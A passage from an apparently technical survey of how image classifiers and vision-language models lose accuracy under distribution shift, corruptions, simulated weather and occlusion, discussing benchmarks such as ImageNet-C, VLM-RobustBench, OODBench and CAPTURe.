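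Miller and colleagues tested how widely the line applies, using more than 3,000 trained models and many other datasets. Some of the models used old techniques, such as comparing an image with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Several of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The r² was 0.997 for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of CIFAR-10 training data moved it along the line.

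They also give a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary, Miller and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

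Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a distance from the boundary, measured in standard deviations. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy starts 1.64 standard deviations from the boundary and ends 1.15 away, so its accuracy falls to 87.5%. One that starts at 99% falls only to 94.8%. The random movement has little effect because, in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses.

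The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a direction that the classifier handles badly. Extra training data that includes examples of the shift can also break it, but in a way that helps the classifier.

The relation also fails for some ordinary shifts:

- On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.
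- When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the r² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images themselves.
- On the wildlife photographs, the r² was 0.881 for networks already trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch, even though Miller and colleagues list this dataset among those with a clear trend.

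The Camelyon17 result matters especially for medical use, because a hospital that picked the model with the best score on other hospitals' slides could end up with one that does no better than guessing on its own slides.

More accurate models can do worse than less accurate ones after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with "nuisance" features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can make the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift negative. Roughly, a model can use irrelevant features to fit mislabelled training examples. This may do little harm while those features stay as they were in training, but it can cause many errors once they change. Web data contain many wrong labels, so a clean benchmark could make a positive correlation look more dependable than it is.

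Someone with a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting can measure accuracy there directly. Without labels, one option is to measure how often pairs of models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where accuracy follows a line, agreement between neural networks tends to follow nearly the same one. A developer can therefore find the agreement line without labels and use it to estimate shifted accuracy. The method depends on accuracy following a line, so it may not work for a case like Camelyon17.

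### Why tests of VLMs as classifiers disagree

An ImageNet classifier always picks one of its 1,000 classes, but a VLM answers in free text, which researchers must match to a class. Some studies have found VLMs far worse at classifying images than older image models, and others have found them about as good as models like CLIP. Kisel and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how the studies ran their tests.

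Multiple-choice questions can make image classification far too easy. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 625 ImageNet photographs in several formats. It scored 99.6% when choosing between the original label and three random wrong options, 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that the vision model EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when choosing from all 1,000 class names. With random options, "suspension bridge" might appear alongside three kinds of animal, so a model could choose correctly without being able to tell one kind of bridge from another.

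When asked to choose from a long list of class names, some models give answers that aren't on it. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of images, GPT-4o for 5.3% and InternVL3.5 for 0.9%. Earlier studies marked such answers wrong, even when they were close to a listed name. Kisel and colleagues used a text model to match each one to the class name closest in meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Its accuracy reached 62.0% when it named the object without seeing a list and its answers were then matched in the same kind of way. GPT-4o did worse without the list (70.9% against 76.4%), so the better format depends on the model.

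Wrong labels also distort the comparison. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet test images, allowing several labels per image. About 38% of the images received more than one label. For nearly 10%, the new labels did not include the original one, and another 4% contained nothing from ImageNet's classes. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% while EVA-02's stayed at 90%, which cut the gap from 13.7 points to 7.7. On images with a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and EVA-02 only 27%, probably because EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, including some of the mistakes.

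The new labels aren't perfect either. The annotators could see 20 suggestions from models, which may have influenced them. A second check covered images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels and the original label also looked wrong. Annotators accepted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half of these cases.

These problems can make a model seem less robust than it is. GPT-4o gave an off-list answer for 3.4% of images whose single new label matched the old one, but for 16.4% of images that contained none of the classes. If unusual images raise this rate from 5% to 15%, strict scoring alone could lower a VLM's accuracy by up to 10 points, even if every off-list answer were a reasonable synonym. A study of shift therefore needs the same format, matching method and care in labeling for both test sets.

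### OODBench

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of matching answers to classes. *OODBench* tests VLMs on whether an image contains a named object, such as a bicycle, and then on the opposite question ("does this image not contain…"), so that a model can't do well by always answering yes. Its roughly 40,000 items come from four existing datasets of everyday scenes and street views.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most VLMs were trained on, so the developers used two other image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to decide what counts as out-of-distribution. For each object the original annotators had marked in an image, both models measured how well its name matched the picture. A model flagged the object if the match was very weak or if another name matched better. Objects flagged by only one model went into a simpler set, OOD-S, and objects flagged by both went into a harder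 one, OOD-H. People then checked a sample.

All ten VLMs scored 22 to 33 percentage points lower on OOD-H than on unflagged items. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on OOD-H (68.7%) than on OOD-S (64.7%), although the developers write that every model's accuracy fell steadily from ordinary items to OOD-S to OOD-H. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores don't describe the best VLMs at the end of 2026.

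The developers selected items much as ImageNet-A did, keeping objects that existing models handled badly. When they replaced the filtering models, CLIP and BLIP-2, with two others, the accuracy of four VLMs changed by at most about 2 points, so the benchmark doesn't depend heavily on CLIP's particular weaknesses. The number of filtering models did matter, with VLMs scoring highest on items chosen by one model and most of them scoring lowest on items chosen by two. The developers chose two partly because they took the lower scores as a sign that the items were closer to being truly out-of-distribution for VLMs. That reasoning is circular if the scores are then used to show that VLMs struggle with out-of-distribution data.

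A bigger concern is that the flagged objects may be hard to notice rather than unfamiliar. The developers include objects that are incidental to a scene, reasoning that training captions mostly describe the main subject. Taken literally, the ranking rule would flag at least two objects in any street scene with a car, a bus and a bicycle, since only one name can match best. A small bicycle at the edge of a photograph may be difficult for a VLM however many such bicycles were in its training data. The developers also report that, for 49 of 50 open models, at most 5% of comparable flagged items had close matches in the training data. This supports their case only if ordinary items have close matches more often.

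Changing the wording of the question can affect accuracy about half as much as changing the images. Prompting the models to work step by step lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items by 14 points and raised Gemini's accuracy on OOD-H by 10 points.

*OODBench* also has harder questions, and how the drop in accuracy on these compares with the drop on easier ones depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising whether objects were present fell from 94.8% on ordinary images to 76.4% on OOD-H. When it had to count two kinds of object and say which was more numerous, its accuracy fell from 30.8% to 24.4%. The absolute drop is almost three times as large for the easier task (18.5 points against 6.5), but the relative drops are nearly equal, at 19% and 21%.

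## How much do changes in light, noise, blur and weather reduce accuracy?

A corruption test degrades the original test photographs, for example with blur or artificial fog, but keeps their labels. Researchers therefore know exactly what changed between the ordinary score and the shifted one. Accuracy falls by anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 percentage points, and people can't reliably predict a model's loss from how bad an image looks to them.

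### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
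- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of distortion has five levels of severity, which gives 75 degraded versions of every image. Developers may train models on other distortions but are not supposed to train them on these, because the aim is to measure how well models cope with unfamiliar distortions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s,c) is the error rate under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

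CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for the model / [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose that AlexNet misclassifies 65%, 72%, 80%, 88% and 95% of images at the five levels of fog, and a newer network 40%, 48%, 60%, 72% and 80%. The sums are 400 and 300, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 75%. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. With clean error rates of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the newer network, it is

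(300 − 5 × 23.9) / (400 − 5 × 43.5) = 180.5 / 182.5 = 99%

The newer network makes a quarter fewer errors in fog, but fog costs it almost as many points as it costs AlexNet.

The actual results for ResNet-50 were similar. Its clean error rate was 23.9% and its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105%, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Some larger networks did improve. ResNeXt-101 had a clean error rate of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

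Hendrycks and Dietterich also judged the classifiers of the time to be far worse than people at handling such images. But Li (2025), in *LAION-C*, reports that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on a newer set of distortions.

An mCE value means little without its baseline, and later studies often replace AlexNet with another model. In one such study, *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a language model chose suitable corruptions for each of six uses, such as artificial clouds for satellite images. CLIP was the most robust of three image-text models overall, but SigLIP, a similar model, did better in some specialised uses. Koddenbrock and colleagues also measured how often a corruption changes a model's answer. This measure doesn't require labels, but it also counts changes from a wrong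 answer to a right one.

### How degraded pixels mislead a network

The first layers of an image network respond to local patterns, such as edges and textures, and later layers combine these into parts and objects. Corruptions disturb the local patterns, and the resulting errors carry through to the later layers.

Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which preserves broad shapes but removes fine detail such as fur. A classifier that relied on fur to recognise a dog can no longer use it. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 69.3% when its training images included copies repainted in other styles, which make texture a less reliable cue.

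Other corruptions change the size of the signals inside the network. For example, a filter might subtract one pixel's value from its neighbour's and pass on only differences above 30. An edge between values of 180 and 80 gives a difference of 100. If the image darkens to a tenth of its brightness, the values become 18 and 8, and the filter passes on nothing. Noise can produce a signal where there is no edge. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 in each pixel, the filter would respond to a blank wall about a quarter of the time. Many networks also rescale their internal signals using averages recorded during training, and these averages no longer match the signals when they shrink or grow.

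Vision transformers, which most VLMs use to process images, first cut each image into small squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each square into a vector. Scrambling or bending the pixels inside a square can produce a vector unlike any from training, even if a person still recognises the scene easily. This can't fully explain why such changes do so much harm, because ResNet-50 doesn't cut images into squares, yet it improved least over AlexNet on frosted-glass blur and elastic stretching.

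### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested VLMs on images altered in 49 ways, including noise, blur, weather, colour changes, warping and masks over part of the image. Forty-two of these alterations have mild, medium and severe versions, and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, have only one, for a total of 133 settings.

The March 2026 preprint covers 11 open models from four families. The later ICML conference version, also called *VLM-RobustBench*, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In both versions, mild glass blur lowers accuracy by about 8 points on average, and the worst alterations lower it by up to 34. The preprint gives detailed results for nine models that answered without reasoning first.

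The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on seeing the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires expert knowledge and offers ten possible answers. They also answered every question with the image removed. The difference is the visual gain:

Visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues then define a relative corruption error (RCE), which is different from the measure of the same name for ImageNet-C. It is the share of the visual gain that an alteration removes:

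RCE = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / visual gain × 100%

Molmo2-8B, for example, answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images, 54.5% with severely "upsampled" (enlarged) images and 40.0% with no images. Its RCE for upsampling is the 33.9-point drop from upsampling divided by the 48.4-point drop from removing the images, or 70%.

Severe upsampling lowered the nine models' accuracy by an average of 30.7 points on MMBench and 8.7 on MMMU-Pro, but the average RCE was similar, at 66% and 73%. The loss was therefore smaller on MMMU-Pro mostly because the models gained less from its images. RCE is less dependable when the visual gain is small. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the MMMU-Pro images, and its average RCE was negative because altered images raised its accuracy by about half a point.

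These are some of the average losses on MMBench, several of them calculated from the separate results for each model or family:

| Alteration | What it mainly changes | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe upsampling (6×) | Image size | 30.7 |
| Severe elastic warping | Layout | 25.3 |
| Severe zoom blur | Fine detail | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | Layout | 10.3 |
| Colour inversion | Pixel values | 10.1 |
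| Severe shot noise | Pixel values | 8.5 |
| Mild glass blur | Fine detail | 8.1 |
| Shrinking to 15% of original size | Fine detail | 7.4 |
| Severe glass blur | Fine detail | 5.7 |
| Darkening to 10% of original brightness | Pixel values | 1.6 |

The figure for darkening may be too low. Another table in the preprint gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, so for the figure to be right, the other six must have lost only 0.4 points on average. Yet darkening turned 3.8% to 6.6% of those six models' answers from right to wrong. Even a 4-point loss would be half the loss from mild glass blur.

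Saxena and colleagues call the contrast between darkening and glass blur a "severity paradox", but they set the severity levels separately for each alteration, so "mild" and "severe" have no common scale. Glass blur normally swaps nearby pixels as well as smoothing the image, and they list only the smoothing as varying with severity. If the swapping was equally strong at every level, the mild version was not really mild, and the extra smoothing in the severe version may have hidden some of the swapping, which would explain why severe glass blur did less harm.

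### Photometric and geometric changes

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The models tolerated some large photometric changes. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the MMBench scores of the Qwen and InternVL families by less than one point, while elastic warping lowered every model's score by more than 23 points. A vertical flip did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions. Older classifiers could also be sensitive to geometric changes. When Hendrycks and Dietterich gradually changed the scale of an image, ResNet-18 switched its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

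But whether a change is photometric or geometric doesn't reliably predict how much it reduces accuracy. Severe shot noise lowered accuracy by about 5 points for Qwen but 13 for Gemma. Rotating the image by 30 degrees, slanting it or changing its perspective was not among the five most harmful severe alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench, so each lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy by at most 5.7 points.

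Some alterations can also change the right answer. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, turning it upside down swaps above and below, and inverting its colours can make a white car black. The answer key stayed the same, so a model that correctly described the altered image could be marked wrong. The largest average loss on MMBench, 5.3 points, was on questions about image style, which some of the alterations change. Photometric changes such as moderate darkening are less likely to cause this problem, unless the question is about brightness or colour.

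The upsampling result is the hardest to interpret. Enlarging an image reduced accuracy about four times as much as shrinking it to 15% of its size, even though shrinking removes detail and enlarging does not remove any of the scene. If the alteration only enlarged the image, a lack of visual information is unlikely to explain the drop.

The models' preprocessing could be responsible. Software may resize an image, cut it into tiles or limit the number of pixels before the vision network receives it, and an unusually large image could trigger a different procedure. But software that shrinks every image to one fixed size would largely undo the enlargement, and a fault in one company's software can't explain why all nine models lost between 26 and 34 points. Alternatively, the test may have done more than enlarge the image, for example by cropping it back to its original dimensions, which would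 remove most of the scene.

Saxena and colleagues don't report whether accuracy recovers when the enlarged images are shrunk back to their original size. If it does, the problem lies in how the models handle large images, and if not, the alteration itself must have damaged the picture. Without this check, the 34-point drop is weak evidence about what VLMs can see.

### Whether reasoning helps

Saxena and colleagues compared two Qwen3-VL models with "Thinking" versions trained to reason at length, which might help a model work out what a degraded image shows from the parts that are still clear. On MMBench, the average accuracy loss from degraded images was about the same for the smaller model (1.9 points without reasoning, 1.8 with it) and slightly larger with reasoning for the larger model (2.5 points without, 3.0 with).

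On MMMU-Pro, reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy on clean images from 35.2% to 50.0%, but its average loss from altering the images also rose, from about 0.5 points to 3.8. The reasoning version was still more accurate on altered images, at about 46% compared with 35%. It probably lost more because it used the images better. Telling the ordinary models to think step by step increased their average losses on both question sets.

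Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, found much the same with six reasoning models and the base models they came from. They took questions that both models in a pair answered correctly with clean images, then corrupted the images. On average, the two models both stayed right or both went wrong in 91% of cases. The reasoning models kept 1.9 points fewer of their correct answers on average. Extra reasoning seems to do little to restore visual evidence that a model has already lost.

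### From the image encoder to the answer

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for where VLMs lose that evidence. They added noise, blur and snow to photographs of common objects, then measured accuracy at the image encoder, at the "projection" that converts the encoder's output for the language model, and at the final answer. For the first two stages, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the object from the model's internal numbers.

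| Model | Encoder, clean → corrupted | Projection, clean → corrupted | Text answer, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 96.6% → 88.2% | 94.1% → 87.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 95.8% → 89.3% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 98.6% → 95.9% | 70.0% → 69.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 95.4% | 38.0% → 38.2% |

Most of the loss was already present in the encoder. The text answers, especially BLIP-2's, appear misleadingly robust because a model that makes poor use of clear visual information has less accuracy to lose when that information degrades. BLIP-2 answered only 38% of the clean questions correctly, even though a probe could identify 98% of the objects from its encoder. Chandhok and colleagues also interpret the result this way.

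The models are old by late-2026 standards, and earlier work had already found these corruptions difficult for VLMs. A fall in the probe's accuracy also doesn't prove that the network has lost the information. A probe trained on clean images may fail because corruption has changed how the network represents an object, in which case a probe trained on corrupted images might still detect the object.

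### CNS-Bench

Filters that add noise or blur can't easily cover a car with snow or turn a photograph into a painting. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to make such changes gradually. For each object class and each type of change, they trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's parameters. The adjusted parameters are

θ* = θ + s × θ_adapter

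where θ stands for the generator's original parameters and s sets the strength of the change. Raising s from zero adds more snow, for example, while largely preserving the object and the composition.

Dünkel and colleagues' benchmark has about 192,000 images of 100 ImageNet classes, with six kinds of weather, such as fog and sandstorms, and eight artistic styles. Strong changes can turn the object into something else, so they used an automatic filter to remove images where this happened. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the intended class.

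An image's failure point is the lowest strength of a change, such as added snow, at which a classifier gets the image wrong. Recording these points for each image showed a difference between snow and a cartoon style that a single average would hide. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but with the cartoon style many occurred abruptly at a strength of 1.5, perhaps because classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's classes.

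The best model can also depend on the strength of the change. With the painting style, ViT, a standard vision transformer, did better than the other designs at low strength but worse at high strength. A developer who expects only light snow or fog therefore needs results at that level, not just an average over all levels.

### Simulated and real weather

Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't reproduce the noise in one taken at night. If a pixel collects N particles of light on average, the random variation, called shot noise, is about √N, so 10,000 particles give about 1% noise and 100 give 10%. Multiplying the pixel values of a daytime photograph by a small number keeps the same low percentage of noise. Real night scenes may also contain headlight glare, and motion blur from longer exposures. The small accuracy loss from darkening in VLM-RobustBench therefore doesn't show that VLMs work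 well at night, and the larger losses from shot noise give reason to doubt that they do.

Simple artificial fog has a similar weakness, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenes, uses a physical formula called Koschmieder's law:

Observed colour = clear colour × e^(−βd) + fog colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, about 55% of an object's original contrast remains at 20 metres, but only 5% at 100 metres. ImageNet-C can't reproduce this because ordinary photographs don't record distance, so it adds a random cloud pattern instead.

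*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares artificial corruptions with real driving images. It tested models trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label each pixel of a street scene, for example as road or car. It measured their accuracy under ImageNet-C-style corruptions of medium severity and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Models that were more accurate on one also tended to be more accurate on the other, with a very strong correlation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same result, along with a strong correlation between artificial snow and ACDC. Both papers conclude that artificial corruptions can replace collecting real bad-weather images.

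A correlation between models' accuracy in artificial and real weather shows whether the artificial test ranks them correctly, not whether it predicts how much accuracy they will lose. If artificial fog lowered every model's accuracy by 5 points and real fog lowered it by 20, the correlation could still be perfect. The correlation could also arise because better models do better on everything. After allowing for that, Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to new photographs. Artificial weather may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but not for deciding whether one is safe to use in fog.

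Dünkel and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy on generated weather with its accuracy on real photographs of bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset that includes the real photographs as a separate test. The classifier scored about 95% on generated weather up to a strength of 1.5. From a strength of 2, its accuracy fell, most of all in fog, but even at the highest strength it stayed higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and noise. Generated weather may also be easier, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

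Developers can adjust a simulation until it reduces performance as much as real conditions do. *Worsening Perception* (2021) did this for a racing vehicle's vision system by adjusting one setting for each type of weather. In the real recordings, fading light late in the day severely reduced performance within 20 minutes. Matching a drop in performance that researchers have already measured is easier than predicting a new one, though, and a setting that works for one vision system may not work for another.

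*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a simulator's rainfall setting is not enough to show that a test is realistic. It says developers should also compare the simulated rain with real rain and check that a vision system's performance falls in the same pattern in both.

*FogDrive* found that two common measures of how closely an image matches the clear original did not predict how well detectors would find objects. Detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than a system that first tried to remove the fog. Adding radar to cameras and laser sensors improved detection at every fog density, which is relevant to Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone.

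Simulated fog can be more useful for training when it is more realistic or varies in density. Fog-removal models trained on the physically detailed images of *SynFog* (2024) worked better on real fog than models trained on earlier simulated datasets. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained on mixed fog densities matched those trained on a single density with 25% less data.

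Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a driver may meet fog, darkness and snow together. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) creates 102 altered versions of each driving scene, 92 of which combine two or three conditions. The accuracy lost under a combination could differ from the sum of the losses under each condition alone. It might be smaller than the sum if fog and darkness would each hide the same distant car. It might be larger if a nearby car is visible in either fog or darkness alone but disappears when both occur together.

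## How well do models recognise objects that are partly hidden?

Image models can often name a partly hidden object. *CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) notes that vision-language models do this accurately for single objects. Models are much less reliable at working out what the hidden part looks like, how many objects are out of sight, or whether the view shows enough to give an answer.

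### Missing and misleading evidence

Amodal completion means inferring the whole of a partly hidden object from its visible part. A driver does this when they see a head above a parked car and assume there is a body below it. Researchers also use the term more narrowly. *REVEAL* (2026), which deals with hidden objects in video, uses it only for reconstructing the whole object, and treats amodal detection (predicting an object's full extent) and amodal segmentation (marking its full outline, including hidden regions) as separate tasks.

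Occlusion can cause errors in three ways. It removes evidence, as when a van hides the wheels of a bicycle. It can add misleading evidence, as when a classifier treats the van's wheels as part of the bicycle. It can also completely hide an object that still matters, as when a child walks behind the van or a forklift hides some of the boxes a model has to count. The model then has to rely on the surroundings or on earlier video frames.

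A black mask mainly removes evidence. It has no parts that a model could mistake for the object's own, but it may cause errors because black rectangles are unusual in photographs. A natural occluder adds its own features, and its position depends on the scene. For example, parked cars hide people's legs more often than their heads.

Masks are convenient because the researcher knows exactly what they cover. In a real photograph, annotators usually have to estimate the hidden outline by hand. According to *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), this is why heavily hidden objects are scarce in two of the main datasets of real images. Average scores on such data therefore mostly reflect how well models recognise lightly hidden objects.

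### Removing patches at random

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out parts of ImageNet photographs. The transformers they tested divide an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. With a random half of the patches blacked out, DeiT-S, a small transformer, still classified 70% of images correctly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, scored 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, scored 37% with 90% of the image blacked out.

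DeiT-S still classified most images correctly with half of each image blacked out, so missing information can't fully explain ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy. The black squares also create false edges across the image, which may disrupt a network built from small local filters. Naseer and colleagues found that the later layers of a transformer concentrated on the visible patches. The correlation between a network's final features for the full image and for the half-removed one was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

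These results don't mean that a transformer could recognise a car that is 80% hidden behind a lorry, because the lorry would cover whole parts of the car. Removing patches at random leaves some of the information about each part, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike. *PatchDropout* (2022) gives the example of a mammogram that kept the information needed for accurate classification when only a random quarter of its patches remained.

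Suppose a dog's head fills 20 of an image's 196 patches, and a test removes 80% of all patches at random. On average, four patches of the head stay visible, and the chance of losing all 20 is only about 1%. But a cushion in front of the dog could hide the whole head while covering only 10% of the image.

Naseer and colleagues also removed the patches that contained most of the foreground object, and transformers again did better than ResNet-50. This is closer to a real obstruction, but the missing patches were still black, so the test did not include the misleading features of another object.

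### Masks in VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues included three kinds of mask among their 49 image alterations. They list accuracy losses only for the five most harmful alterations for each model at each severity, so the published figures for masks are incomplete:

| Mask | Mild, medium and severe settings | Published losses on MMBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10%, 30%, 50% | Severe: 9.0 for Molmo2-4B, 5.7 for Qwen3-VL-30B |
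| Random position | 5%, 15%, 25% | Mild: 1.2 for Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-30B |
| Grid | 10%, 20%, 30% | Mild: 1.1 to 2.8 for five models |

The fifth-place entries set an upper limit on the missing figures, so no mask can have lowered any of the nine models' MMBench accuracy by more than 12.7 points, less than half the loss from severe upsampling. Masks also barely changed the gap between models. Qwen3-VL-30B made about 65% as many errors as Gemma-3-12B on masked images and 63% on clean ones.

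The severe centre mask probably did more harm because it is larger and because photographers usually centre their subject. Saxena and colleagues placed the masks without regard to the question, so a mask might cover empty sky in one image and the only object that matters in another. The average loss can therefore be small when most questions are unaffected but a few have become impossible to answer.

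### Modelling the parts and the occluder

Researchers can test how models handle misleading evidence by pasting other objects over the target. OccludedPASCAL3D+, for example, does this with cut-outs on photographs of vehicles, furniture and other objects, and groups the images by how much of the target is hidden.

Training on partly hidden objects may not be enough to make a model recognise them reliably. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a standard convolutional network did not reliably classify real images of partly hidden objects even after training with severe occlusion. The paper proposes changing the end of the network. A standard classifier combines features from the whole image, including those of the occluder, whereas a compositional network models which parts each type of object contains and where they usually appear. If a region of a supposed car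 doesn't resemble anything expected there, the network can treat it as an occluder and discount it. The network learned to locate occluders from class labels alone.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that the most robust versions combined this method with features that change little under occlusion. The improvements were over older convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet-50, so they don't show that the design would beat a modern transformer. A model of expected part positions may also work better for rigid objects such as cars than for people, whose limbs move.

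### Whether VLMs understand what is hidden

Random pasting can produce implausible scenes. To avoid this, Liu, Gao and colleagues' *Beyond the Visible* (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest an object that might belong in each photograph, then created the object with an image generator and pasted it in. The researchers removed unnatural results by hand, leaving 1,365 of 40,000 images. They knew what each new object hid because they had the original photographs.

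They tested 22 VLMs on five tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best overall score, 62.2%, against 89.6% for three volunteers who each answered 500 of the questions:

| Task | Gemini-2.5-Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one named object hides part of another | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Decide whether an object is partly hidden | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| Choose the right description of the whole object | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
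| Reason about the whole object, such as how many tyres a truck has | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
| Estimate how much of the object is hidden | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |

On average, the 22 models chose the right description 57.3% of the time when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% of the time when at least 40% was. Many models were close to chance at telling whether an object was partly hidden, and most of the open models missed more than half of the objects that were. Three models scored about 5 points higher overall when they reasoned before answering, but they still scored far below people.

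### Counting hidden objects

In *CAPTURe*, Pothiraj and colleagues tested whether VLMs can count objects they can't see. They took 924 real photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bottle caps in a grid, and put a black box over part of each pattern. They told the models to assume the pattern continued behind the box and to give the total. A second set contained 1,250 simple generated images of dots or squares.

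For a true count y and an answer ŷ, the error is

Error = |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|) × 100%

In one photograph of 20 bread rolls, GPT-4o answered 16, an error of 4/36, or 11%. The average errors on the real photographs were:

| Model | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% |

On a sample of 100 photographs with the box, three students had an average error of 3.8% and the four VLMs 26.8%. But most of the VLMs' error was also present without the box, so the gap mainly reflects poor counting. CountGD, a specialised counting program that does not try to infer hidden objects, did better than the VLMs, with an error of 10.3% on the 149 masked photographs used to test it.

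Pothiraj and colleagues separated the two difficulties by giving models the objects' coordinates as text. GPT-4o's error fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the coordinates of the visible objects, and to 2.9% with those of all the objects. The 6.3-point difference between the last two figures is a better estimate of how much trouble the hidden objects caused than the 1.4 points in the table. The table's comparison looks too favourable because the box also covers objects that GPT-4o might otherwise have miscounted.

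All four models date from 2024. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting models on newer tests, including ones with hidden objects, if prompted to locate each object before counting.

### False reports and unjustified answers

In *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a black box in an image hides at least one object of a given type. In one image, the box lies outside a complete circle of chairs, so a person can tell that it probably doesn't hide another chair, but GPT-5.6-Terra answered that it did.

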